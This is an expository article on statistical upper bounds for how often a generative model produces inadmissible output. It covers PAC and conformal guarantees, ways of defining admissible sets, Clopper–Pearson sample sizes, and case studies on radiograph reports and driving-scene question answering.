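# Bounding the probability that a generative model produces an inadmissible output

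## Generators, admissible sets and failure probabilities

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, computer code or other material by drawing at random from a probability distribution. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the best-known kind. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next, so any claim about the model's reliability has to be about probability. This raises two questions: how likely the model is to produce an output outside the set of acceptable ones, and whether that probability can be given an upper bound, with a stated confidence, from a limited number of outputs.

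Much of the theory comes from probably-approximately-correct (PAC) learning, which grew out of machine learning research in the 1980s, and conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets of answers with a controlled error rate. Both predate today's generators, and applying them here takes some care because "fails at most once in a thousand" can stand for several different mathematical statements.

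### Failure on a single prompt

x denotes the prompt and Y the generator's output, capitalized because it is random. The generator draws Y from a distribution p(·|x), which assigns a probability to every possible output given x. A language model makes this draw one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked. For statistical purposes, anything that changes these probabilities produces a different generator. This includes changing the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution over tokens.

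The admissible set A(x) contains the outputs that count as acceptable for x. "Rome" belongs to it when the question concerns the capital of Italy and not when it concerns France. The set usually has many members, because people can phrase a correct answer in many ways. An output outside the set is a failure, and the failure probability on prompt x is

r(x) = P(Y ∉ A(x)), with Y drawn from p(·|x).

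*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines this probability using a set of undesired responses instead of a set of admissible ones. A checker, which may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, labels each output harmless or harmful. The failure probability is the probability of a "harmful" label on one fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it the query-risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability.

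Nobody can compute r(x) by listing the outputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^640 sequences of length 128. The alternatives are to sample or to find an indirect argument.

Even a tiny r(x) can matter. Angell and colleagues give the arithmetic for a million queries a day, each with a failure probability of one in a million: on average one failure a day. (The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 0.63. Their footnote approximates it by multiplying the number of queries by the probability, which works only while the product stays well below 1.)

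### Where the randomness comes from

The prompt, the output and the test data are all random. An analyst can model the prompt as a draw X from a distribution D over prompts. The generator then samples an output. Earlier, a tester collected a finite batch of test data, S, which could have come out differently. The randomness in S is easy to forget because the batch is already fixed by the time anyone reads the result.

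*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part between questions, since some are harder than others, and a part within each question, since a model's answer can change from run to run. Running the model many times on each question averages away the second part but not the first. In one of Wang's examples, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both always give the same answer to the same question, so there is no sampling noise. A's score would still vary with a standard deviation of 5 questions from one set of 100 to the next, so B's lead of two is not reliable evidence that B is better.

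The US standards institute NIST makes a similar distinction in *New Report*, which summarises its 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions of a test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. There is more uncertainty about generalized accuracy because the choice of questions adds to it. In one example, a group of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two tasks, but the average does not show how differently their performance varied. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question and varied more between questions. On judging whether logical arguments are valid, the pattern was reversed.

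A study's findings can depend on which source of randomness it leaves out. Safety evaluations have mostly varied the prompt and sampled only one or a few outputs for each, a practice that both Angell and colleagues and Nazeri and colleagues criticize. Angell and colleagues report that, for some prompts, harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples.

### Average and worst case

The average failure probability, R = E[r(X)], is the probability that drawing a prompt from D and then an output for that prompt results in a failure. The worst-case failure probability, r_max, is the largest value of r(x) over all prompts.

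Take 1,000 equally likely prompts. On 990 of them the generator never fails, and on the other 10 it fails one time in ten. Then R = (990 × 0 + 10 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.001, while r_max = 0.1, a hundred times larger. Other generators share that average and differ in everything else:

| Generator | Average R | Worst case r_max | Chance of at least one failure in 20 tries on the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
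| Fails one time in ten on 10 prompts, never on 990 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| Fails one time in a thousand on every prompt | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Always fails on 1 prompt, never on 999 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

A tester who draws a fresh prompt each time, samples one output and records only pass or fail cannot tell these three apart, however long the test runs, because in each case the trials fail independently with probability 1 in 1,000.

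The average also depends on D, not just on the generator. If half the traffic came from the ten bad prompts, R for the first generator would rise to 0.05 with no change in the generator, and r_max would stay the same.

Jones and colleagues define quantities that fall between the average and the worst case. Their "behavior frequency" is the share of prompts on which r(x) exceeds a chosen threshold; for the first generator and a threshold of 0.05, it is 1 percent. Their "aggregate risk" is the chance of at least one failure when the generator produces one output for each of n prompts. For 1,000 prompts drawn at random, it is 1 − 0.999^1,000, about 0.63. Their "worst-query risk" is the largest r(x) among n sampled prompts, not among all prompts. A sample of 100 prompts misses all ten bad ones with probability 0.99^100, about 0.37, and in that case the worst-query risk is zero although r_max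 is 0.1.

### Two parameters, ε and δ

A PAC guarantee has two numbers in it: with confidence at least 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most ε. The first number, ε, limits how often the generator fails. The second, δ, limits how often the testing procedure yields a false bound. For a fixed generator with average failure probability R, and a bound U that the tester computes from the test data S, the statement is

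P( R ≤ U(S) ) ≥ 1 − δ, with the probability taken over S,

and ε is the value of U(S) on the data that the tester in fact collected.

Suppose the result is ε = 0.01 at δ = 0.05. R is a fixed but unknown number, either below 0.01 or not, and the 95 percent confidence describes the procedure, so δ = 0.05 does not mean that 5 percent of outputs fail. If a hundred laboratories each applied the procedure to their own generator and published the resulting bound, the expected number of false bounds would be at most five. The guarantee does not limit how far off a false bound can be.

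With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.001, a tester can be very confident that a generator fails at most one time in five. Swapping the two values gives a much stricter limit on failures, one in a thousand, but much less confidence that the limit holds. Standard conformal prediction has only one such number, because it takes a single probability over both the calibration data (the labelled examples that set its threshold) and the new case. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents this theorem alongside its PAC counterpart, in which one probability is nested inside another.

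### From learned classifiers to tested generators

The two-part guarantee goes back to Valiant (1984), *A Theory of the Learnable*, which studies programs that learn to recognise a concept from examples. Valiant calls a class of programs learnable if some algorithm, for every program f in the class and every distribution of positive examples, takes a feasible number of steps and, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, produces a program g that never accepts a negative example and rejects positive examples with a total probability of at most 1/h. He uses h for both bounds but remarks that two independent parameters would be more precise. Later work uses ε for the error of g and δ for the probability that learning fails.

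Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn that holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions. The problem is to find how many draws make one 99 percent sure of having seen types that make up all but 1 percent of the marbles. If unseen types still account for 1 percent or more after all the draws, then every draw had at least a 1 percent chance of producing a new type, yet fewer than S draws did. Valiant shows that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to make this improbable, where h = 100 for the 1 percent thresholds used here. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions.

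A generator that somebody else has trained, and that a tester only samples, is in one respect a simpler object. In Valiant's setting the data select the classifier, so the same luck that flatters a bad candidate also makes the algorithm more likely to choose it. A candidate with error above ε gets through m independent examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). With N candidates, the chance that any bad one gets through is at most N·e^(−εm), and keeping this below δ takes

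m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For a million candidates, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 1,682. A fixed generator is a single candidate, N = 1, and 300 clean tests suffice. The saving disappears if testing turns back into selection. A developer who tries twenty system prompts (standing instructions to the model) on the same test data, and reports one that came through clean, has N = 20 and needs 600.

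Separating the two jobs is old advice for classifiers. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends that researchers report results with a bound computed on test data. A fixed classifier gives one label per input, but a generator's output is still random after the prompt is known, so each trial consists of a prompt, a sampled output and a verdict on the pair.

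### What the test data must be like

The calculation above assumes that the trials are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same distribution and the result of one doesn't affect the others. A tester can arrange this on a single fixed prompt by sampling afresh each time, but it is harder to arrange over a population of prompts. Suppose a tester draws 10 of the 1,000 prompts above and samples 100 outputs on each, for a total of 1,000 outputs. The first generator passes about 90 percent of the time, because the ten prompts usually include none of the bad ones. It would pass 37 percent of the time if the tester instead drew 1,000 prompts independently and sampled one output on each.

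Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Examples are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If we shuffle the 1,000 prompts and draw them one at a time, the first is bad with probability 10/1,000. If it is bad, the second is bad with probability 9/999, so the draws are not independent. They are still exchangeable because every order is equally likely, and exchangeability is enough for conformal prediction, as Li and colleagues note. Test prompts from spring and users' prompts from autumn are not exchangeable if people have begun to ask different things.

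### Estimates, certificates and vacuous bounds

An estimate is a best guess at a quantity, while a certificate is a bound on it, proved under stated assumptions. If a generator passes all of 100 independent trials, the natural estimate of its failure probability is zero. The certificate at 95 percent confidence is an upper bound of about 0.03, because a generator with that failure probability would still pass all 100 trials almost one time in twenty.

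Nazeri and colleagues criticize the methods of Angell and colleagues and of Jones and colleagues for giving estimates without any guarantee of accuracy. That description is fair, but a guaranteed bound can also be useless if it is vacuous, meaning that it is true but excludes nothing of interest, such as a failure probability of at most 1. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled a language model at temperature 0.7 and saw no harmful output, the standard method gave a lower bound of zero on the probability of harm, which is true of every generator. A good estimate of one in ten thousand would be more useful to someone deciding where to look for failures.

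### Four questions for a claimed guarantee

Take the claim that a chatbot "gives a safe answer 99.9 percent of the time".

1. Which set? "Safe" may mean that no forbidden word occurs, that a classifier raised no alarm, or that a doctor would sign the answer, and the failure probability differs for each.
2. Which randomness? The 0.1 percent may refer to repeated sampling on one prompt, to an average over some population of prompts, or to the worst prompt of all. If it is an average, the population needs naming.
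3. Which confidence? Without a δ the figure is an estimate. With one, it matters whether the developer fixed the generator before drawing the test data or used those data to choose it.
4. Which assumptions? A proof may need independent trials, or only exchangeable ones, and it may take the checker's verdicts as correct. Mathematics cannot settle whether next month's prompts will resemble the ones in the test.

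## What can count as an admissible output

Because nobody can list every acceptable answer to a question, people write a rule that classifies each output as admissible or inadmissible. A bound on the failure probability covers only the failures that this rule catches. Most rules in use are of five kinds.

### Common ways of drawing the set

A formal predicate is a condition that a program can evaluate without judgement, such as that the output parses under a grammar, passes a set of unit tests, or contains no banned word. A flight booking can satisfy the grammar and still name the wrong city. The simplest checker in Nazeri and colleagues is a blacklist of tokens, which would miss a slur spelled out of several harmless tokens. Any word list also misses a politely worded threat.

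Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they come closer to what a programmer wants, but only for the inputs somebody thought of. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), AI agents looked for inputs that break programs that had passed the official tests for programming problems. Among 20,375 audited submissions, one agent, Codex, found 589 with a verified bug, and five agents together found 906, or 4.4 percent. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. Some of the benchmark's tests rejected working code because they required details that the task description never mentioned, while others passed incomplete fixes.

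Code that passes good tests may still be unwelcome. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejected changes were only badly written, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

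Another common rule is that the output must agree with a reference answer written in advance. If the reference is "Rome", an exact comparison rejects "It's Rome". *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer has too many equivalent forms to score them all. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework that extends conformal methods to generative models, suggests having a language model judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. Some questions are too open-ended to have a reference, and sometimes the reference is wrong.

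An entailment criterion requires every claim in the output to follow from a source text, so it needs no reference answer. It suits summaries and questions about documents, but it doesn't catch omissions. If a leaflet reads "Take two tablets a day, and never with alcohol", the summary "Take two tablets a day" follows from it but leaves out the safety warning. An empty summary also passes, because it makes no claims. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to require that a summary keep a stated fraction of the important sentences.

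A company that deploys a chatbot may care more about whether its outputs stay on topic than whether they are true. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) divides all token sequences into a target domain, such as answers to health questions, and everything else. The forbidden set contains the sequences outside the target domain that carry some risk. The bounds count only forbidden outputs as failures, so they don't cover gibberish, which is off topic but not forbidden, or false medical advice, which is on topic. Emde and colleagues say their method probably can't separate similar sentences with opposite meanings.

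A human reviewer can weigh all of these considerations at once, but human verdicts are inconsistent. METR's maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, without being told which changes were human-written, and accepted only 68 percent of them. When verdicts vary this much, "admissible" has to mean admissible to a particular reviewer on a particular day, unless the definition averages over several people. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use such an average in an experiment on image generators that reproduce their training data. Ten people rate each image, and its admissibility is the fraction who consider it new rather than a copy.

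### Failures that later text cannot repair

Some of these rules, once broken, stay broken whatever the rest of the output contains. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, call such rules safety properties, which require that "something bad never happens". *Model-Checking Linear-Time Properties of Quantum Systems* (2011) credits Alpern and Schneider with the precise definition, in which every run of the system that violates the property has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, such that every possible continuation of it also violates the property. The simplest case, in *The Coarsest Precongruences Respecting Safety and Liveness Properties* (2010), is that a particular action b never occurs, which is equivalent to banning a word in text.

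Nazeri and colleagues carry this over to language models by requiring the set of harmful outputs to be closed under continuation:

if y ∉ A(x) and z begins with y, then z ∉ A(x).

We call A(x) prefix-closed because every prefix of an admissible output is also admissible. Equivalently, any output that starts with an inadmissible prefix is inadmissible. Their analogy is a robot that hits an obstacle, since nothing it does afterwards undoes the collision.

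Many useful definitions lack this property because later text can repair a bad start. Half a program may fail unit tests that the finished program passes. An output that begins "The capital of Italy is Milan" may become admissible if it continues "Sorry, that's wrong, it's Rome." The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) also define co-safety, where a good prefix guarantees success whatever follows. For example, a requirement that the reply give the emergency number is met once the number appears, but failure can't be confirmed until the reply ends.

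Prefix-closure lets a monitor that reads the output token by token stop the generator at the first bad prefix without discarding anything that would have been admissible. It also simplifies the arithmetic, because the probability of a bad prefix gives a lower bound on r(x) without any need to examine the continuations. Suppose a banned phrase consists of three tokens, and on some prompt x the model generates them in order at the start of its output with conditional probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The phrase then has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, and every continuation of it is a failure, so r(x) is at least 0.001.

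A checker may not satisfy the closure condition. Nazeri and colleagues require only query access to the checker, but their calculation assumes that once a text is labelled harmful, every continuation of it is too. A classifier might well flag "Mix bleach and ammonia" and then clear the longer text "Mix bleach and ammonia and you get a toxic gas, so keep them apart". One solution is to count an output as a failure if the checker flags any prefix of it. This makes the definition prefix-closed, but it also counts some good warnings as failures.

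### One output, at least one, or all of them

So far the definition has applied to a single output. A generator can also return several candidates for one prompt, or a long series of replies in a session, and then there are three different claims to make:

- This output is admissible.
- At least one of these outputs is admissible.
- Every output in the session is admissible.

Much of the conformal work on language models aims at the at-least-one claim. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), the goal is a set of answers C(X) for which

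P( some y in C(X) is correct ) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the user tolerates. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show how this claim relates to the claim about all outputs. Grade each output separately, 1 for admissible and 0 for not. The at-least-one claim concerns the maximum of the grades and the all-outputs claim concerns the minimum. Adding an output can never lower the maximum and can never raise the minimum, so a method that promises at least one good answer becomes safer by returning more, and a method that promises only good answers becomes safer by returning fewer.

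The gap between the claims is large. The chances below assume that ten outputs are independent and equally likely to be admissible.

| Chance that one output is admissible | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.0000000001 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.000006 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.999999 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | more than 0.999999 | 0.90 |

A generator that is wrong 70 percent of the time can carry a true "97 percent" guarantee that at least one of its ten answers is good. How useful this guarantee is depends on whether the user can identify the good answer. A programmer can run ten candidate programs through a test suite and keep one that passes, but a patient with ten conflicting pieces of medical advice has no such test.

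The number of candidates a user would need also depends on whether the outputs are independent, so an average success rate is not enough to work it out. Suppose the generator is always right on 30 percent of prompts and always wrong on the rest. A single output is admissible with probability 0.3, but generating ten outputs for the same prompt does not improve the chance of getting an admissible one, because they are either all right or all wrong.

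The claim about a whole session is the most demanding. If each reply independently fails with probability 0.001, a session of 200 replies has no failures with probability 0.999^200, or about 0.82. "No reply in this session fails" is also a safety property of the session, even if the rule for a single reply isn't one, because a later good reply cannot undo an earlier failure.

### Four tests for a definition

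A low failure probability means little if the definition of an admissible output is too loose. Most such definitions fail at least one of four tests. The set of admissible outputs should exclude those that would do damage, and whether an output belongs to the set should depend on the prompt. Someone has to be able to check whether an output is admissible. A generator also shouldn't be able to satisfy the definition just by being vague or refusing to answer.

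Emde and colleagues define their target domain as a set of replies, not of prompt-reply pairs, so whether a reply is admissible cannot depend on the prompt. They give the example of a tax chatbot replying "Once a year", which is a fine answer to "How often is a tax report due?" but terrible advice in answer to "How often should I shower?" Their definition has to place the reply inside the domain for both questions or outside it for both. It also doesn't exclude vague replies such as "That depends on your tax position", which is on topic but doesn't answer the question.

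They left the prompt out because their method judges a reply with a second model that never sees it, so an attacker can't sway that model's score directly by rewording the question. (How this produces a bound is covered in the later section on trusted models.) They propose training the chatbot to be explicit, so that it would answer "You should shower once a year", which is off topic whatever question came before it. This works as long as the chatbot does write that way, but that is an assumption about the generator that the definition doesn't enforce.

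The other weak point is checking. Emde and colleagues can't enumerate the forbidden set, so in practice they certify against a finite collection of off-topic texts that stands in for it. It is common to give up some coverage this way for a definition that can be checked. The rule "nothing that would ever harm a user" excludes every output it should, but nobody can check it, while a list of banned words is trivial to check and excludes very little.

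Refusal is harder to classify because it is sometimes the right response. A chatbot should refuse to help with tax fraud but should not refuse to say when a tax report is due. A definition that depends on the prompt can count the first refusal as admissible and the second as a failure. Counting refusal as admissible for every prompt causes problems. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues do something close to this in a footnote of *Conf-Gen*. Their theorem needs some setting of the method that always reaches the target. They point out that such a setting can always be created by adding an extra output, Abstain, and counting any sequence that contains Abstain as meeting the target. Taken literally, this would count three wrong answers followed by Abstain as a success, and a system that always abstained would meet every target.

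They openly say that the method gives no non-vacuous guarantee for such a sequence. The device is harmless as bookkeeping, provided that the developer also reports how often Abstain appears. Xu and colleagues include this in the guarantee by separately bounding the probability that the system answers and the probability that its answer is correct when it does.

Vague outputs should be treated the same way. In the image experiment, a picture unrelated to the request counts as admissible because it isn't a copy of anything. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues asked their raters to label such pictures "medium" and plotted their share next to the guarantee. Most of the images that passed were both new and relevant. In another of their experiments, a chatbot asks clarifying questions before it answers, and a conversation is admissible if the last version of the user's question is unambiguous. The guarantee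 covers only whether the chatbot asked enough questions, so its final answers could all be wrong without affecting the result.

### Chest radiograph reports

A medical study shows most clearly how much the definition matters in practice. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) kept the generator fixed and changed the rule for an admissible report. They took 293 cases from a public database of chest X-rays, using one per patient because several cases from the same patient would not be exchangeable with the rest. MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, wrote ten candidate reports for each case. The conformal methods then had to choose a set of candidates that contains at least one admissible report with probability 0.70 or, in a second round, 0.55.

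Two radiologists graded all ten reports for 97 of the cases against the images. Their rubric, CLARITY, has twelve categories of finding, such as fluid around the lungs. For each category they marked whether it was relevant to the patient and whether the report had it correct, incorrect or missing. A report was admissible if it got every relevant category right, and 39.4 percent of the generated reports did. The radiologists also graded the original reports, written by doctors, and found 30 of the 97 inadmissible, so any rule that uses the originals as its reference treats their mistakes as correct.

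The automatic alternative was CheXbert, a program that turns a report into a fixed list of labels, one for each possible finding. The strict version of the rule accepts a generated report only if every label matches the original's. Kontogeorgis and colleagues abandoned this version because it left too few admissible candidates to calibrate on. Xu and colleagues observe a similar limit in methods that rely on repeated sampling, which cannot reach 70 percent coverage unless the samples include a correct answer in at least 70 percent of the calibration cases.

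The looser version scores the overlap between the findings in the original and generated reports with F1, which is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the findings in both reports, FP those only in the generated report, and FN those only in the original. A generated report passed if it scored 0.4 or more. Suppose the original mentions fluid around the lungs and a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the chest and can collapse a lung), and the generated report mentions only the fluid. Its F1 is 2/(2 + 0 + 1), or 0.67, so it passes easily even though it misses an emergency. A report that finds the fluid, misses the pneumothorax and invents two other findings also passes, with a score of 2/5, or 0.4.

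So the looser rule made calibration possible by admitting reports that a radiologist might reject. Across the 97 cases, the average F1 score of a case's ten reports had a correlation of −0.13 with the share that the radiologists accepted (95 percent interval −0.34 to 0.09), so there was no sign that a higher score meant a better report. Of the 14 automatic measures in the study, GREEN, which checks for clinically significant errors, correlated most strongly with the radiologists' judgments, at 0.70.

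Kontogeorgis and colleagues tried two conformal methods, SCOPE-Gen and Conformal Language Modeling (CLM), each with two ways of scoring a set of reports. "Count" uses only the number of reports in the set, and "max" also uses their quality scores. They randomly split the 97 graded cases 100 times into 77 for calibration and 20 for testing. A run was valid if the method produced a finite set of reports, regardless of coverage on the test cases. Each cell below gives the coverage, the average number of reports in the set, and the number of valid runs out of 100. The column headings give the rules used to judge coverage.

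| Target | Method | CheXbert, F1 of at least 0.4 | Radiologists' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | SCOPE-Gen (count) | 0.72 / 6.56 / 100 | 0.73 / 8.63 / 100 |
| 0.70 | SCOPE-Gen (max) | 0.69 / 5.88 / 90 | 0.62 / 5.50 / 31 |
| 0.70 | CLM (count) | 0.62 / 9.12 / 2 | 0.64 / 8.91 / 6 |
| 0.70 | CLM (max) | 0.71 / 8.43 / 4 | 0.65 / 8.02 / 3 |
| 0.55 | SCOPE-Gen (count) | 0.61 / 3.04 / 100 | 0.60 / 3.05 / 100 |
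| 0.55 | SCOPE-Gen (max) | 0.58 / 3.20 / 100 | 0.56 / 3.07 / 100 |
| 0.55 | CLM (count) | 0.72 / 8.70 / 48 | 0.72 / 7.84 / 48 |
| 0.55 | CLM (max) | 0.67 / 6.80 / 50 | 0.70 / 7.80 / 55 |

At the lower target, the two rules give similar results. At 0.70, the radiologists' rule is harder to satisfy. SCOPE-Gen (count) needs more than eight of the ten reports, and the "max" version fails in 69 of 100 runs. The coverage figures are averages over valid runs only, so those based on two to six runs are a poor guide to coverage on a new split. CLM improved with more calibration data, and on all 293 cases its valid runs under the CheXbert rule at the 0.70 target rose to 44 (count) and 43 (max).

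A developer without radiologists would calibrate with CheXbert and hope that the result also held under radiologists' judgment. Kontogeorgis and colleagues simulated this by calibrating on the 196 ungraded cases and using the radiologists' grades to measure coverage on the other 97. SCOPE-Gen fell just short of its targets, with coverage of 0.67 to 0.68 when it returned about five reports and 0.53 to 0.54 when it returned about two. With 97 cases, chance could easily explain gaps of that size. CLM exceeded both targets but returned between eight and ten reports.

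But the near-agreement depends on the F1 cut-off. With the cut-off raised to 0.5, CLM found no finite set for the 0.70 target, and at 0.6 neither method did. For the 0.55 target, a cut-off of 0.6 made SCOPE-Gen return five or six reports where two had nearly been enough, and its coverage by the radiologists' rule rose to about 0.70. The cut-off affected coverage mainly by changing how many reports the doctor would receive.

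Coverage rose slowly with set size in these tests. Average set sizes of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 reports gave coverage of 0.53, 0.60, 0.67, 0.71 and 0.77. The last figure is the maximum, because the sets of ten contained every candidate report, and in about 23 percent of cases none was admissible. No threshold could therefore have reached 80 percent coverage with these reports. If each report had independently had the same 39.4 percent chance of being admissible, ten reports would have included an admissible one more than 99 percent of the time. The maximum may differ for another system, since the graded cases came from one database and one generator, and were only those that two radiologists finished in the time available.

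## Bounds from counting failures in independent samples

Once a developer has settled what counts as admissible, the simplest way to bound the failure probability is to sample outputs and count the failures. Assume for now that the checker's verdicts are correct and that the tester draws a fresh prompt from D for every output. Each trial then fails with the same probability R, whatever happened in the others. (The same arithmetic bounds r(x) if the tester keeps one prompt x fixed and samples it repeatedly.)

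### No failures in n trials

A generator with failure probability R passes n independent trials with probability (1 − R)^n, which shrinks as R grows. The upper bound U is the value at which a clean run has probability exactly δ:

(1 − U)^n = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If R is above U, a clean run has probability below δ. The procedure of claiming "R ≤ U" after a clean run therefore produces a false claim with probability at most δ for any generator, which makes the claim a PAC guarantee.

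For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is about ln(1/δ)/n. At 95 percent confidence ln(1/δ) = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, and the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Solving for n instead gives the number of failure-free trials that a claim of R ≤ ε needs, n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε):

| ε | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
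| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |

The required number of samples, n, grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so raising the confidence by cutting δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies n by only 2.3. Cutting ε by a factor of ten multiplies n by ten.

A generator can also meet the claimed bound and still be likely to fail the test. One that fails once in 2,000 outputs has half the failure rate that a claim of 0.001 allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure.

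### When some trials fail

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the argument to any number of failures. If the tester sees k failures in n trials, the one-sided upper bound is the value of U that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. The left side is the probability that a generator with failure probability U would fail k times or fewer. With k = 0 only the term (1 − U)^n remains, and the formula reduces to the one above.

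With 4 failures in 1,000 trials, the observed failure rate is 0.004 and the 95 percent upper bound is 0.0091. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.001, a tester needs about 4,740 trials if one of them fails, 6,290 if two do and 7,750 if three do. If the tester decides in advance to run 7,750 trials and allow up to three failures, the generator with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 has a 46 percent chance of passing, about double its chance in the zero-failure test.

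Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which also gives a lower bound and assigns half of the error probability to each side. For the 1,000 trials above, the two-sided 95 percent interval runs from 0.0011 to 0.0102. The lower bound is useful for proving that a generator is unsafe. Someone who only wants an upper bound would run extra trials needlessly. With no failures, the lower bound is zero, and establishing an upper bound of 0.001 takes 3,688 trials instead of 2,995.

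Hoeffding's inequality is easier to compute and appears often in machine learning theory. It limits the chance that the true rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more to e^(−2nt²), so keeping that chance below δ takes

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

trials. For t = 0.001 at 95 percent confidence, this is about 1.5 million. After a clean run, Hoeffding's inequality therefore needs 1.5 million trials to support the claim that Clopper–Pearson supports with 2,995. The ratio is 1/(2ε), so it worsens as the target gets stricter. The waste arises because the inequality has to hold for every failure rate, including one half, where the observed rate is noisiest. The variance of a single trial is R(1 − R), which is 0.25 at one half and about 0.001 at R = 0.001. Hoeffding's formula makes no use of the difference. Its advantage is that it also covers scores anywhere between 0 and 1, where Clopper–Pearson needs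 a yes or a no.

### Why the size of the output does not matter

The only information these formulas use about each output is whether the checker returned yes or no, so they treat a ten-second video made of millions of numbers the same way as a coin toss. The calculation doesn't use the number of possible token sequences (10^640), the number of parameters in the model, or how its developer trained it. A tester who has access only to the outputs can therefore compute the bound as easily as the developer can.

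Most of the effort goes into judging the outputs. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each would need about 250 hours to judge 2,995 outputs, and 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, to judge three million.

### Certifying language models with Lumos

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this kind of counting. A Lumos program describes a population of prompts as a graph, whose nodes might be road users, diseases or questions and whose edges connect related ones. On each run, the program samples part of the graph at random, builds a prompt from it, sends the prompt to the model and passes the response to a checker. After n runs, it computes a confidence interval for the probability of a good response, usually by Clopper–Pearson. The interval applies only to the population the programmer described, which may not resemble real users' prompts.

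Their main experiment tests two models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes. There were three tasks, each in clear weather and in heavy rain, with 200 samples for each combination. (One reported score, 83.2 percent, is not possible with exactly 200 yes-or-no results, so the number must have varied a little.) The 95 percent intervals for the probability of a correct answer are between 0.07 and 0.15 wide:

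| Task | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Does the car need to stop? | Llava | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Does the car need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

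Failure rates this high can be detected even with intervals this wide. The intervals would be too wide to certify a good model, since even 200 correct answers out of 200 would leave a one-sided upper bound of 0.015 on the failure probability.

Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's result on right turns in the rain a critical safety failure. The road in those scenes is always clear, so the only correct answer is yes. In the failure they print, the model's answer is not to turn because visibility is poor. This is a mistake under their definition, but not an obviously dangerous one. Llava's failure is worse because its answer is that the road is clear when a barrier stands in front of the car.

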